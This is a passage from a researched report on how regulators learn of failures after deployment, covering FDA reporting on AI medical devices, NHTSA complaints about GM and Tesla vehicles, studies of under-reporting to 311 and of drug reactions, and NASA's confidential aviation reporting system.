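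Warnings would also have to come quickly. Half of the 43 recalled devices were recalled within 458 days of authorisation. A separate study led by Tinglong Dai of Johns Hopkins University linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls, of which about 43 per cent came within a year of authorisation, MedTech Dive reported in 2025. Many hospitals may have barely started using a device by then.

### A surgical navigation system before and after AI

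TruDi shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. In 2021 Acclarent, then a unit of Johnson & Johnson, announced that TruDi's software would now use machine learning. Reuters compared reports to the FDA from before and after the change. In TruDi's first three years or so on the market, without AI, the FDA received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. Since AI was added, it has received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events. They describe injuries to at least ten people between late 2021 and November 2025. One patient leaked cerebrospinal fluid from the nose, a surgeon punctured the base of another's skull, and two had strokes after damage to a major artery.

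The second period is only about a year longer than the first, so reports per year rose roughly ninefold, from under three to about 25. This could have happened because AI made the system less accurate, but there might be several other explanations.

The most obvious explanation is that surgeons may have used TruDi far more often. Sales of a new device usually start low, and Acclarent promoted the AI version as "a leap forward". Reuters doesn't say how many operations used the device. More frequent reporting of problems could also account for part of the increase. If surgeons did three times as many operations a year, and the share of problems reported also tripled, reports would rise ninefold with no change in the risk to each patient.

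Publicity and litigation could have raised that share. Both stroke patients sued, alleging that the AI had contributed to their injuries. A company that learns of an event through a lawsuit may have to report it, and surgeons who hear of the case may start reporting faults they once would have ignored. The FDA also sometimes receives several reports about one incident. The Reuters investigation cannot have prompted the reports it counted, because it was published afterwards, in February 2026. The dates of the reports would help to separate these explanations by showing whether reports jumped soon after hospitals installed the new software or after the lawsuits became public.

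Even if TruDi did become less accurate, the AI may not be the cause. Acclarent has said that the machine learning identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and works out the shortest valid path between two points that the surgeon chooses. Most of the injury reports allege that TruDi gave surgeons the wrong position for their instruments, which could be a fault in the tracking rather than the AI. According to the lawsuits, the same surgeon performed both operations that led to strokes, so the two cases are not independent evidence about the device.

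Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says no credible evidence links TruDi or its AI to the alleged injuries. It says the reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use" when something went wrong. Acclarent has denied the allegations in both suits and says it distributed the system but did not design or make it. Integra is right that a report does not establish a cause, as the FDA also says. But that is true however many reports there are, so it does not explain the increase.

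A ninefold rise in reports, including some of very serious injuries, is a good reason to investigate. The FDA could ask for the number of operations each month, the software version used in each, and the system's records from the operations that went wrong. Outsiders do not know whether it has done so, because the health department does not discuss possible or ongoing compliance matters. The lawsuits might produce better evidence than MAUDE can. One alleges that Acclarent set a target of only 80 per cent accuracy for some of the new technology. A court order currently bars the public from seeing the material behind that claim.

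### Hospitals that the FDA recruits

Few reports in MAUDE come directly from the people who use the devices. Health facilities file about 0.5 per cent of them and voluntary reporters about 0.7 per cent, according to *National adverse event reporting for medical devices in Israel, 2013–2024*. In Israel, facilities file 3.3 to 8.6 per cent and voluntary reporters 1.5 to 3.9 per cent. The American figure for facilities is low partly because hospitals usually report serious injuries to the manufacturer, which then writes the report that the FDA receives.

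The FDA hears directly from some hospitals through MedSun, a network of over 300 clinical sites that it launched in 2002. The sites send in reports through a secure website. An April newsletter from the FDA (2026) prints several of these reports, which contain much of the detail missing from the AI reports in MAUDE. In one, a patient got a full-thickness burn from a warming device that was under her during nine and a half hours of surgery. The hospital explained that the instructions call for skin checks every 20 minutes, which staff cannot do during an operation. It sent both of its warmers to the manufacturer, which found no fault, and noted that the device keeps no record of its settings. Another report describes a doctor who kept having trouble inserting a pressure catheter, although the product had not changed.

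Only someone at the bedside could make these kinds of observation. However, none of the reports in that newsletter concerns an AI model, and the FDA chose them and edited some for clarity, so they may be better than most. Neither Babic and colleagues nor Ren and colleagues separated MedSun's reports from the rest, so they did not test whether recruited sites report more often and more fully. That is plausible, because the FDA works with these sites and can go back to them with questions. A simple check would be to compare the share of blank fields in reports from MedSun sites and from similar hospitals outside the network.

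### The FDA's plans for monitoring AI devices

The FDA's newest project relies less on reports. The agency has contracted ECRI, a patient safety nonprofit, to monitor how AI devices perform in real use, ECRI (2026) announced on 3 December. Hospitals that join will provide 12 months of operating data, and ECRI will test selected devices in its own laboratory, according to a Taiwanese news report by 康 (2026), *FDA 授權 AI 醫材突破 1,600 款 攜手 ECRI 建立醫院監控系統追蹤實測成效*. A public website will show how the devices perform.

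This is active surveillance, and if the data include every use of a device, it will supply the exposure counts that MAUDE lacks. It could also detect drift and differences between hospitals if someone compares the AI's answers with the patients' actual diagnoses. In November, ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, was still looking for hospitals and gave no timetable, contract value or names of participants, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). The hospitals that can supply a year of usable data are likely to be the ones that already test their models, so the small independent hospitals that do the least testing may be left out again.

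ECRI is also collecting individual reports. In August it extended its device problem reporting network to cover AI errors, and by November it had begun to receive reports of them.

The FDA also wants manufacturers to do more monitoring. Its 2025 draft guidance says they should have a plan to identify and respond to changes in a device's performance after it goes on sale, as *From Bench to Bedside* explains. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for views on monitoring, among other topics, in a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. The paper had drawn more than 500 comments by November, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Neither document imposes requirements on manufacturers yet.

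Any monitoring scheme will have to track software versions. *From model failure to system harm* cites a finding that 44.9 per cent of radiology AI devices have had software updates, and if a year of data mixes two versions, good results from one could hide bad results from the other. The FDA will also need staff who can interpret the results. Current and former employees told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 people in the unit that tested devices' algorithms, including for loss of accuracy over time, were laid off or chose to leave in early 2025. The health department says the agency is still recruiting people with AI expertise.

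## Vehicle owners' complaints to the US road-safety regulator

Voluntary reporters file less than 1 per cent of American reports about medical devices. Car owners are much readier to complain, and send NHTSA about 75,000 complaints a year. In *Identifying and Investigating Vehicle Safety Defects* (2014), Calvin Scovel, then inspector general of NHTSA's parent agency, the Department of Transportation, told a Senate subcommittee that complaints were the primary means by which NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation decided whether to investigate.

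Complaints also go directly to the agency rather than through the manufacturer, which matters because manufacturers sometimes hide what they know. In March 2014 Toyota agreed to forfeit $1.2 billion after admitting it had concealed information about faults that made its cars accelerate unintentionally.

### From complaint to recall

An owner can complain online, by phone or by letter. Staff read the complaints and pick out those that might involve a safety problem. In 2019 they judged that 32,482 of 75,267 complaints (43 per cent) needed further review, according to the inspector general's 2023 audit, *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process*.

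When several complaints seem to describe the same fault, an investigator opens an "issue" and looks for more evidence, such as the warranty claims and other data that manufacturers must submit every quarter. The investigator rates the issue green, yellow or red, depending on how often the problem occurs and how badly it could hurt someone. The investigator also scores it against the office's other open issues. The leading candidates for investigation go to a weekly "Hot Issues" meeting, and the office's director decides whether to investigate.

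An investigation normally starts with a preliminary evaluation, in which the office asks the manufacturer for the complaints it has received, its crash records and technical data. If the problem still looks serious, the office moves to an engineering analysis, which should take no more than a year and can include vehicle tests and surveys of owners. The manufacturer can announce a recall at any point, and if it refuses, NHTSA can order one.

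NHTSA opened 88 investigations in 2019, about one for every 855 complaints. Complaints lead to new defect inquiries even less often than that. From 2018 to 2021 the office opened an average of 17 preliminary evaluations and four engineering analyses a year, so most of the 88 must have been other kinds, such as petitions and checks on earlier recalls.

The remaining complaints may still have been useful. One investigation can draw on hundreds of them, and NHTSA oversaw 966 recalls that year. The auditors say manufacturers often chose to recall vehicles after discussions with the agency, before it had opened an investigation. It is unclear how many of those recalls resulted even partly from owners' complaints.

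### The General Motors ignition switch

In September 2003 NHTSA received a complaint that the engine of a new Saturn Ion had shut off when the driver's knee hit the keys. General Motors (GM) had built the Ion, the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other models with an ignition switch that moved too easily. If the switch slipped out of position, the engine stopped and the air bags could lose power just before a crash. According to *NHTSA's Efforts To Identify Safety-Related Vehicle Defects* (Scovel, 2015), contractors entered the complaint in NHTSA's database under two categories, "Unknown or Other" and headlight switches. GM also filed a report to the agency about a Cobalt's ignition key under "Engine and Engine Cooling".

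By November 2007 a screener at NHTSA had gathered enough evidence to propose an investigation into air bags that had failed to inflate in Cobalts and Ions. A senior official, noting the fatal crashes, wrote that it "looks like one we want to jump on". A panel of the office's managers rejected the proposal. They believed, wrongly, that the air bags had not inflated because the drivers were not wearing seat belts and the cars had left the road. One of the office's air bag investigators had also found that complaints of this kind were about as common for similar cars.

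The comparison was sensible, but it used only half of the evidence. Some owners complained that their engines cut out, and others that their air bags had not inflated. The same defect caused both problems, but counting only the air bag complaints could not reveal it. To connect the two, someone had to realise that a turned key could disable an air bag. The agency's files on a fatal Cobalt crash in Wisconsin included a report in which a state trooper named the ignition switch as a possible cause, and data from the car showing that its power was in the "accessory" position. NHTSA's own crash investigators had suggested the same explanation.

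The panel wanted someone to watch for new cases, but the screener who got this job left the agency in 2008 and nobody took it over. GM began recalling the cars in February 2014 and eventually recalled 8.7 million. By June 2015 the known toll was more than 110 deaths and 220 injuries. Some of these people had already died by 2007, but an investigation that year might have saved many of the others. From the start of 2003 until just before the recall, NHTSA received 9,266 complaints about the affected models, though many were probably about other problems.

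### What the auditors found

The case led to an audit, which Scovel presented to the Senate in June 2015. One employee read every complaint, nearly 78,000 in 2014 or about 330 a day, and spent half of each day on other work, which left about 45 seconds per complaint. The employee passed roughly a tenth of them to eight specialised screeners, and nothing ensured that anyone would look at the rest again, an arrangement Scovel called a "single point of failure".

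It probably did not cause the failure in 2007, when managers rejected the proposal after it had got past the screeners, but it did do damage later. Between 2013 and the recall, NHTSA received 926 complaints about the affected cars, and the employee forwarded 27 of them, or 3 per cent, to the specialised screeners. Eleven of the 27 alleged that the front air bags had not inflated. The specialised screeners dropped all eleven, noting either that they saw no trend or that the hazard was minimal.

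In 2016, NHTSA reorganised the office so that its divisions cover particular manufacturers instead of particular vehicle systems. This should make it easier to connect a stalling engine with a faulty air bag in the same model. Staff also seem to take more complaints seriously. In 2019, 43 per cent needed further review, while the lone screener used to pass on a tenth, though the two figures may not be comparable.

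The office was still slow. The 2023 audit examined 35 investigations from 2018, 2019 and 2021, and 33 had missed their time targets. Engineering analyses from 2018 and 2019 had been open for an average of 1,001 days. Preliminary evaluations from 2021 averaged 296 days, about half as long as those from 2018 and 2019, but this may not be a real improvement, because the auditors picked the 2021 cases by judgement instead of at random and half of them were still unfinished. Staff blamed the volume of correspondence, manufacturers' requests for more time and, for petitions, the need to word refusals tactfully.

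The office could also take a long time to open investigations into serious issues. The auditors selected the two issues with the highest priority scores in each of the office's five divisions. More than eight months later, the office was still reviewing five of the ten, including three it had rated red. In another case, the office decided not to investigate because it expected the manufacturer to act. When staff checked four months later, the manufacturer had done nothing and could not recall the conversation. The office had lost track of the ignition switch problem in much the same way, after managers agreed to monitor it.

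NHTSA accepted ten of the auditors' twelve recommendations in full. It refused to write a procedure for negotiating with manufacturers, but agreed to record the outcomes. It planned to merge its separate databases by 2025 and asked for money to hire 26 more people. By October 2025 the office also had an Advanced and Emerging Technologies Division, which was checking companies' crash reports on automated driving, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025). There is little sign yet that cases move faster. The evaluation of Waymo vehicles passing school buses took 385 days, more than three times the 120-day target, and one of the Tesla cases below took more than four years.

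### Red lights and Tesla's Full Self-Driving

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) can steer, brake and change lanes, but the driver must supervise it and remains legally responsible. On 7 October 2025 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of reports that cars using FSD had broken traffic laws, mostly by running red lights or moving into oncoming lanes. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the public summary of the case, covers about 2.9 million cars and 58 incidents.

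| Source | Incidents | Crashes | People injured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints to NHTSA | 44 | 3 | 5 |
| Company crash reports and news media | 14 | 11 | 18 |

Of the 44 complaints, 41 described a violation that did not end in a crash. The other sources contributed mainly crashes. NHTSA lists 11 company reports, which matches the number of crashes in the second row, so the news stories probably added three incidents that did not involve a crash. The sources differ partly because companies only have to report crashes. But without the complaints, NHTSA would have known of 14 incidents instead of 58 and would have had hardly any evidence about cars that ran red lights without hitting anything.

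The figures do not show that the complaints came before the crashes, and some owners may have written in afterward. The dates of the individual reports would show the order. If most of the complaints came first, that would be a strong argument for treating them as a warning system.

The two sources also tend to cover different drivers. A driver who is watching the road can brake when the car heads for a red light, and can then file a complaint. A driver who is looking at a phone may not notice the violation unless the car hits something, in which case Tesla has to report it. If an inattentive driver's car commits a violation without crashing, it may appear in neither source.

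Some complaints include details that matter to the case, alleging that the car's screen showed the wrong signal or that FSD gave no warning of what it was about to do. PBS reported that Tesla has repeatedly said the system cannot drive itself and that drivers must be ready to intervene at all times. NHTSA agrees that the driver is responsible, but it is asking whether FSD's mistakes leave an attentive driver enough time to step in, and drivers who have tried to do so are best placed to answer.

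NHTSA worked with Maryland's transportation authority and state police and learned that several of the incidents had happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland. One car running a red light might be the driver's fault, but when several do so in the same place with the same software engaged, the software is the more likely cause. NHTSA understands that Tesla has since fixed the problem at that intersection, but this may not help drivers elsewhere if the fix was specific to Joppa.

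By 3 December NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 company reports and four news stories, according to its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). News of the investigation may have prompted some of the 18 new complaints. In the letter, NHTSA asked Tesla how many miles its cars drove each month with FSD engaged, which the complaints don't show. It also asked for the software and map versions in use at each incident. With the mileage and version data, NHTSA could work out whether violations became more or less common after a given update.

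### Tesla's reply

Tesla did not immediately comment when the case opened, but it issued an update to FSD that week, TribLive reported. Its formal answers to NHTSA were due on 19 January 2026. A week earlier, Tesla told the agency that a keyword search had left it with 8,313 records to read by hand, at about 300 a day, and that it was dealing with three large NHTSA requests at once. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 February to answer most of the questions. Tesla asked for more time again on 19 February, according to Electrek (2026). Another NHTSA memo, dated 20 March, moved the last deadline for Tesla's accounts of individual crashes to 17 April.

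Some of this delay is reasonable. Tesla said its search returned many records unrelated to traffic violations, and someone has to sort them. But the number of records also suggests that little of the evidence reaches the regulator. If only one in 50 described a real violation, Tesla would have about 166 cases in that set alone, twice as many as NHTSA had in December.

The evaluation still appears to be open after 14 months, with no recall or engineering analysis. The public may never see much of what Tesla sent. In a separate inquiry into FSD, one of the company's responses was entirely confidential, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025).

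Company crash reports also have weaknesses, so NHTSA could not simply use them in place of complaints. In October 2025 it was auditing Tesla because the company had filed numerous reports several months or more after the crashes. Senator Markey's office pointed out in a letter that Tesla's automated reporting receives no data if a crash destroys the car's communications equipment, so some of the worst crashes may be missing. Outsiders may learn little even from the reports that do arrive. In November 2026, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, described three more deadly crashes in NHTSA's records and asked what the public could learn from files so heavily redacted.

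### Unexpected braking

An earlier Tesla case began with many more complaints and ended without a recall. Owners reported that their cars suddenly braked on the highway for no visible reason while the driver-assistance system was on, a problem that became known as "phantom braking". NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 16 February 2022, and its *ODI Resume* (2022) lists 354 complaints in nine months among an estimated 416,000 cars.

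The agency closed the case on 29 June 2026, after 1,594 days. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) gives a final count of 1,182 complaints to the agency and 25,731 reports to Tesla, with no crashes. Cars typically slowed by 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds, stayed in their lane, and sped up again when the driver pressed the accelerator. New reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. NHTSA cited the low danger to drivers, but said that closing the case did not rule out a defect.

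The unexpected braking that drivers reported was a real problem. Tesla had stopped using radar in mid-2021 and switched to cameras alone, and NHTSA found that some of the pattern in Tesla's data matched that change. Many drivers described sunny days with shadows on the road, which might confuse a camera. In February and March 2022 Tesla released two software updates aimed at unexpected braking, which suggests that the company also considered the problem real.

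The critics seem to have been mostly wrong about the danger, though. People are more likely to report a crash than a scare, so if the braking had often caused crashes, some should have appeared among the nearly 26,000 reports. The braking could still have been hazardous in rarer circumstances, such as when a lorry was close behind on a wet road.

NHTSA deserves only limited credit for the improvement. The first update came out in the month the case opened, so Tesla must have begun work on it earlier. The agency did not send its first request for information until 4 May, after both updates. Tesla's customers and the press had been complaining for months and were probably the main source of pressure, although the prospect of an investigation may have helped.

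It is also hard to tell from the complaints how well the updates worked. In its letter of 4 May, NHTSA (2022) put the total at 758, so about 400 complaints arrived in the 11 weeks after the case opened, just as Tesla was sending out the fix. That was more than in the previous nine months. NHTSA noted that complaints tended to arrive around public events such as an earlier recall and the opening of the case. If publicity caused much of the rise, complaints must have fallen partly because the publicity faded. Drivers may also have got used to the braking, stopped using the feature, or seen no point in complaining twice. Still, a drop to three complaints in six months is so large that the problem itself almost certainly became much rarer.

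Tesla's figures provide an unusual check on what share of reported problems reaches NHTSA. Tesla received nearly 22 reports for each complaint to the agency. Some owners evidently reported many times, since the closing summary counts 3,547 separate vehicles. Even if that count includes every vehicle reported to either Tesla or NHTSA, at least two-thirds of the cars with reported braking were never mentioned in a complaint to NHTSA. But an early-warning system only needs to spot the pattern, and the agency had enough complaints to do that within months.

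Because the case closed without a recall, Tesla did not have to file a public account of the fault, the versions affected and the remedy, as Waymo did for its school-bus defect. Owners know that the braking became less common, but they don't know what Tesla changed.

### Robotaxis with no owner at the wheel

In both Tesla cases, most of the early evidence came from drivers. They drove the same car every day, could feel it brake and see the light it was about to run, and would notice if it behaved differently after an update. NHTSA's complaint form is called the Vehicle Owner Questionnaire. A driverless taxi has no such driver. Its owner is often the company that built it, and a passenger might ride in the back for 15 minutes, looking at a phone, and never see the same car again. When NHTSA began investigating Waymo cars for passing school buses, it had no complaints from the public about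 the problem.

Tesla's driverless service began commercial rides in Austin in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, on 3 September 2026, according to NHTSA's *OVSC Resume* (2026). Three weeks later the agency received a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The petition's evidence was links to three social media videos. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), dated 9 October, lists four incidents, none of them a crash. Three are the videos, and the fourth may be the petition itself. Tesla did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026).

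A few clear recordings of robotaxis can mean more than the same number of complaints about ordinary cars, because a robotaxi fleet is small and its cars run the same software. Three videos would be a poor basis for an ordinary defect inquiry; the braking case had more than 300 complaints behind it. NHTSA puts the number of robotaxis at about 1,000, but that figure is doubtful. Tesla does not disclose the size of its fleet, and volunteers who track the cars had counted only a few dozen in June, according to *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026). Lambert suspects that the agency used registrations, which would include cars not yet carrying passengers.

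NHTSA must answer a petition, unlike a complaint, and the deadline in this case is about 21 January 2027. If the agency denies a petition, it must publish its reasons, whereas someone who files a complaint may never learn what happened to it. The agency often answers late. Petitions in the 2018–19 audit sample had been open for an average of 339 days, and the agency took 695 days to deny one of them.

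In December 2026, NHTSA rejected a petition about sudden acceleration that covered an estimated 2.2 million Teslas, having found no evidence that the alleged electronic flaw caused the incidents it reviewed (Lee-Jones, 2026, *NHTSA Rejects Tesla Sudden Acceleration Recall Petition*). The petitioners' claim concerned what had happened inside the car, which is hard to prove from outside. Speeding past a school is easier to prove because the limit is posted and anyone with the right equipment can measure a car's speed.

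Videos from passers-by can only partly replace owners' complaints. People film what surprises them and post what they think others will watch, so the videos leave out robotaxis that slowed down properly. If NHTSA grants the petition, it can ask Tesla for the speed of every car in every active school zone, which the company's logs presumably contain. Without waiting for NHTSA or Tesla, police in Austin could also use a speed gun outside a few schools to record the speed of every robotaxi that passes.

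## Who reports and who stays silent

Tesla's files showed that NHTSA had never heard about most of the cars whose drivers reported sudden braking. Few complaint systems have a second set of records to check against. If one neighbourhood complains half as often as another, it may have half as many problems, or its residents may be half as likely to report them, and complaint counts alone can't distinguish the two. Researchers have found several ways to tell the difference, but have mostly used them on fallen trees, floods and drug reactions, not on AI.

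### Timing the second caller

New York's 311 line receives over three million reports a year. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, analysed requests about street trees from mid-2017 to mid-2020 to find out how long a dangerous branch hangs over a street before anyone calls. The city has no record of this delay, because it learns of the branch only from the first call. But several people often report the same branch, and the city logs the duplicates.

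The first report establishes that the branch is there. The researchers start a clock at that moment and stop it when an inspector or work crew arrives, or after 100 days if nobody has come. They count the further reports in the meantime, ignoring repeat calls from the same person, and add up the results for similar incidents:

reporting rate = further reports ÷ total days on the clock

Suppose 100 branches are observed for a combined 1,000 days after their first reports and attract 250 further reports, or one every four days. If passers-by report branches independently and at a steady rate, the average wait is the same before the first report as after it, so the first report also took about four days on average. Observation can't stop at the second report, because then the count would be zero for every branch. Inspectors may come sooner when more people report a branch, but the researchers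 proved that this does not spoil the estimate as long as the stopping time depends on the reporting rate only through the reports already received.

A regression then separates the effect of the place from the effects of the kind of problem, the tree's condition and the inspector's risk score. For a hazardous tree in poor condition, the average reporting delay was 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 in Queens. For roots damaging a pavement or sewer, it was 111 days in Manhattan and 221 in Queens. The gap was wider between census tracts, which are areas of a few thousand people. Reporting was about three times as fast in downtown Manhattan tracts as in Queens tracts. It tended to be faster in denser, richer, whiter and better-educated areas, but no single characteristic explains much of the gap. For instance, an increase of one standard deviation in the white share of the population was associated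 with only 5.8 per cent faster reporting.

The ratio of delays between boroughs is more reliable than the delays in days. The delay estimates exclude about two-thirds of incidents, which the model puts in a group that gets no second report, so they may be too short. But if people don't call because they assume someone else has, the method overstates the delay.

It also works only for problems that several strangers can see, which rules out many AI failures. A robotaxi stuck at a junction for an hour might attract several independent calls, but only the user sees the bad advice a chatbot gives them. Slow reporting also matters more when a failure is brief, because the failure may end before anyone reports it. The estimated delays imply that a hazardous tree that was a danger for only a week would go unreported 4 per cent of the time in Manhattan and 20 per cent in Queens.

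New York's parks department, where Bhandaram worked, was considering three changes in response. It could order incidents by when they probably began instead of when someone called, spend more in neighbourhoods that report late, or send inspectors there without waiting for calls. There is little sign of much change so far. In *Redesigning Service Level Agreements*, a follow-up about the department's promised response times, Liu and Garg (2024) write that the department has not finished revising those times or incorporated their findings.

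Faster reporting would have solved only part of the problem. The most dangerous incidents typically took two days from occurrence to repair in Manhattan and 14 in Queens. In the Bronx, residents reported quickly but the city was slow to act.

### Places that never call

When nobody on a street calls, there are no duplicate reports to analyse. *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing* (Agostini, Pierson and Garg, 2023) uses reports from neighbouring areas instead. An area that reported no flooding after Hurricane Ida in 2021 was probably dry if the areas around it reported none either, but it probably flooded if they all reported floods. For each census tract, the model estimates the chance of a flood and the chance that residents would report one. It assumes that no report is false.

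Over three storms, the estimated reporting rate was on average 24 per cent higher for white residents than for Black residents, which fits the tree study. The model can also help decide which places with no reports to visit. When the researchers chose the 100 tracts with no reports that were most likely to have flooded, allowing for unequal reporting brought the share of non-white residents in the chosen tracts closer to their share of the population.

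This does not prove that the model found the right tracts. The researchers fitted it to reports from about the first four hours and tested it on reports from the following week. A version that assumed equal reporting everywhere did just as well on the main measure, with an AUC of 0.682 against 0.680. The test could hardly show whether the model found the right tracts, because the later reports were affected by the same unequal reporting.

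Heating failures are even harder to detect, because only the people in the building notice them. Boxer's *Estimating Reporting Bias in 311 Compliant Data* describes using a model to estimate how often a building's heating should fail, given its structure, and then looking for neighbourhoods with fewer calls than expected.

Inspections made without waiting for a complaint provide a more direct check. In *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks*, Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025) collected over a million New York inspections of streets, parks, rodents, food sellers and other businesses, leaving out those that a complaint seemed to have prompted. A model trained only on 311 reports hardly predicted what inspectors later found (a correlation of 0.10, where 1 is perfect). Adding past inspection results raised the correlation to 0.53.

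The model's simplifications may partly explain the weak result, and reports were fairly informative about rodents. Still, a city that ranked neighbourhoods by complaints alone would often send inspectors to the wrong ones.

### Drug reactions that never reach the regulator

Drug safety researchers have been measuring under-reporting for decades. They look for every reaction in a group of patients, for example by reading all their medical notes, and then count how many were reported to the regulator. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 such studies from 12 countries. A median of 94 per cent of reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the results lay between 82 and 98 per cent.

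Estimates of reactions from reports vary widely across that range. At 82 per cent there are between five and six reactions for every report, and at 98 per cent there are 50.

Doctors do not reliably report serious reactions either. In general practice, the median under-reporting rate was 95 per cent for all reactions and 80 per cent for serious ones. In hospitals, it was 95 per cent even for serious reactions. Individual hospitals can do far better. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites an Australian centre that had reported 71.6 per cent of its severe skin reactions. It also cites a Canadian count in which the national programme had received reports of only 4 per cent of cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction.

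Newer studies do not suggest much improvement. Weber, Bartel and colleagues (2026), in *Increasing the reporting of adverse drug reaction‐related hospitalizations*, studied four Swiss hospitals that had sent the regulator an average of 18 reports a year, although Swiss law requires health professionals to report serious reactions. The researchers used diagnosis codes to identify likely admissions, read 814 patients' records and confirmed 200 cases. They estimate that the hospitals admit roughly 500 people a year because of drug reactions. The hospitals had therefore reported at most about 4 per cent of these admissions, since some of the 18 reports concerned other reactions.

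Reporting was even worse at a Quebec heart and lung hospital. *Underreporting of adverse events to health authorities by healthcare professionals* (Lavallée, Corbin and colleagues, 2024) found 302 serious adverse events in 500 randomly chosen records from 2018 to 2021, and no evidence that anyone had reported any of them. Canada made such reports compulsory for hospitals in December 2019. In the two years after that, the hospital filed 76 reports, all about events outside the sample. If the sample is typical, those 76 were about 0.4 per cent of some 20,000 serious events.

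This figure probably overstates underreporting. The study counted any undesirable medical event in a patient on medication unless another cause was proven, and patients in a heart hospital have many such events because they are ill. Still, at least some of the 302 very likely deserved a report.

Patients mention more problems when someone asks. *Medication Monitoring in a Nurse-Led Respiratory Outpatient Clinic* cites a trial in which patients reported 1.5 to 5.1 per cent of their drug-related problems to their doctors unprompted. A questionnaire listing known reactions raised this to between 29 and 49 per cent.

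### What television did to a drug's safety record

Publicity can multiply reports within weeks. *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding* describes New Zealand patients' switch to a generic version of venlafaxine, an antidepressant. The national monitoring centre received six reports a month before any press coverage, about 25 a month after newspaper stories, and 79 a month during the four months when television covered the subject. In the four months without television coverage between August 2018 and March 2019, it received 24 reports in total, again six a month.

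The drug is unlikely to have become 13 times more harmful and then returned to normal. But stimulated reporting may not explain the whole increase, because some patients may really have felt worse. The study examines the nocebo effect, in which people who expect side effects experience them. Either way, a regulator looking only at the totals could have blamed the drug for an increase caused by television coverage.

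Official attention does not always raise reporting at once. Segec, Slattery and colleagues (2020), in *Does additional monitoring status increase the reporting of adverse drug reactions?*, examined 11 medicines that European regulators had listed for additional monitoring. Reports rose gradually afterwards, but none of the medicines showed an immediate jump, perhaps because few patients read regulators' lists.

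### Why an institution might not report its supplier

A resident risks nothing by reporting a fallen tree, but a hospital, school or city agency has more to consider before reporting its own supplier, starting with the work of making the report.

Staff time is the easiest obstacle to measure. In the Swiss hospitals, screening a record took a median of one minute, and compiling and sending a report took a median of eight. At that pace, screening 814 records and sending 200 reports takes about 40 hours, which four hospitals can manage if the work is assigned to someone. The Swiss researchers could start from codes that mark an illness as drug-related. Hospitals have no such code for a mistake by a model, so finding AI failures would take longer.

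People may also stay silent because they doubt that anyone will respond, and sometimes they are right. According to Liu and Garg, New York's parks department completed about 48,000 tree inspections in 2019, against 75,000 requests, though this does not show that disappointed callers stopped calling. *Retrospective Analysis of Adverse Drug Reactions From a Teaching Hospital*, a 2026 paper from a hospital in south India, lists lack of feedback, lack of time and fear of legal consequences as possible reasons why the hospital's monitoring centre received only 139 reports in five years. It did not measure the effect of any of them. Lack of knowledge may matter as much as fear; in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023) note that their earlier review found under-reporting strongly related to health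 professionals' knowledge and attitudes.

Fear of liability may discourage reports of AI failures too. A hospital that reports a fracture missed by software also creates a record that its own doctor missed it, and the patient's lawyer may ask for that record. If the hospital says nothing, outsiders may never learn of the error.

None of these studies measured the effect of confidentiality clauses or of dependence on a supplier, so the argument that either discourages reporting is based on reasoning. A clause that forbids a school from sharing its false gun alerts would stop other schools from noticing that they have the same problem. The clause could keep the school silent even if a court would not enforce it, because a head teacher is unlikely to hire a lawyer to check.

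A hospital that keeps its patient records on Epic's software depends on the company and cannot easily leave, so it may want to stay on good terms with it. The University of Michigan still published damaging results from its test of Epic's sepsis model, and its hospitals went on using the model. But universities reward researchers for publishing, and a small rural hospital has no such motive. Austin's school district had no contract with Waymo to lose, which may have made it easier to send a lawyer's letter.

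The law can require institutions to report, but the Quebec and Swiss results suggest that a legal duty achieves little if nobody checks whether they do.

### Immunity for pilots who report

American aviation has tried to make reporting safe for those who report. The pilots' association AOPA recounts that United Airlines had reported a similar incident before a 1974 TWA crash, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) said it did not know what to do with the information. The FAA then tried to run a reporting scheme itself, with little success. In 1976 it handed the task to NASA, which does not police pilots.

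The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System lets pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics report anything they believe compromised safety. The FAA pays for it, and NASA runs it and keeps the reporters' identities confidential. A federal regulation, quoted by NASA (2016), bars the FAA from using the reports in enforcement unless they concern accidents or crimes.

Pilots who report that they broke a rule can get limited immunity from penalties. The conditions listed by NASA (2017) include sending the report within ten days and having had no violation in the previous five years. Pilots therefore benefit from reporting, whereas a doctor who reports an AI scribe's mistake gets nothing in return.

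NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* counts 106,087 reports for 2023 and over two million since the system began. Confidentiality and immunity probably explain much of this volume, since the FAA's own scheme achieved little, but the totals do not show what share of incidents people report. The totals depend on how much people fly, and fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020. Immunity may also skew which incidents pilots report, because they have the most reason to report when they have broken a rule.

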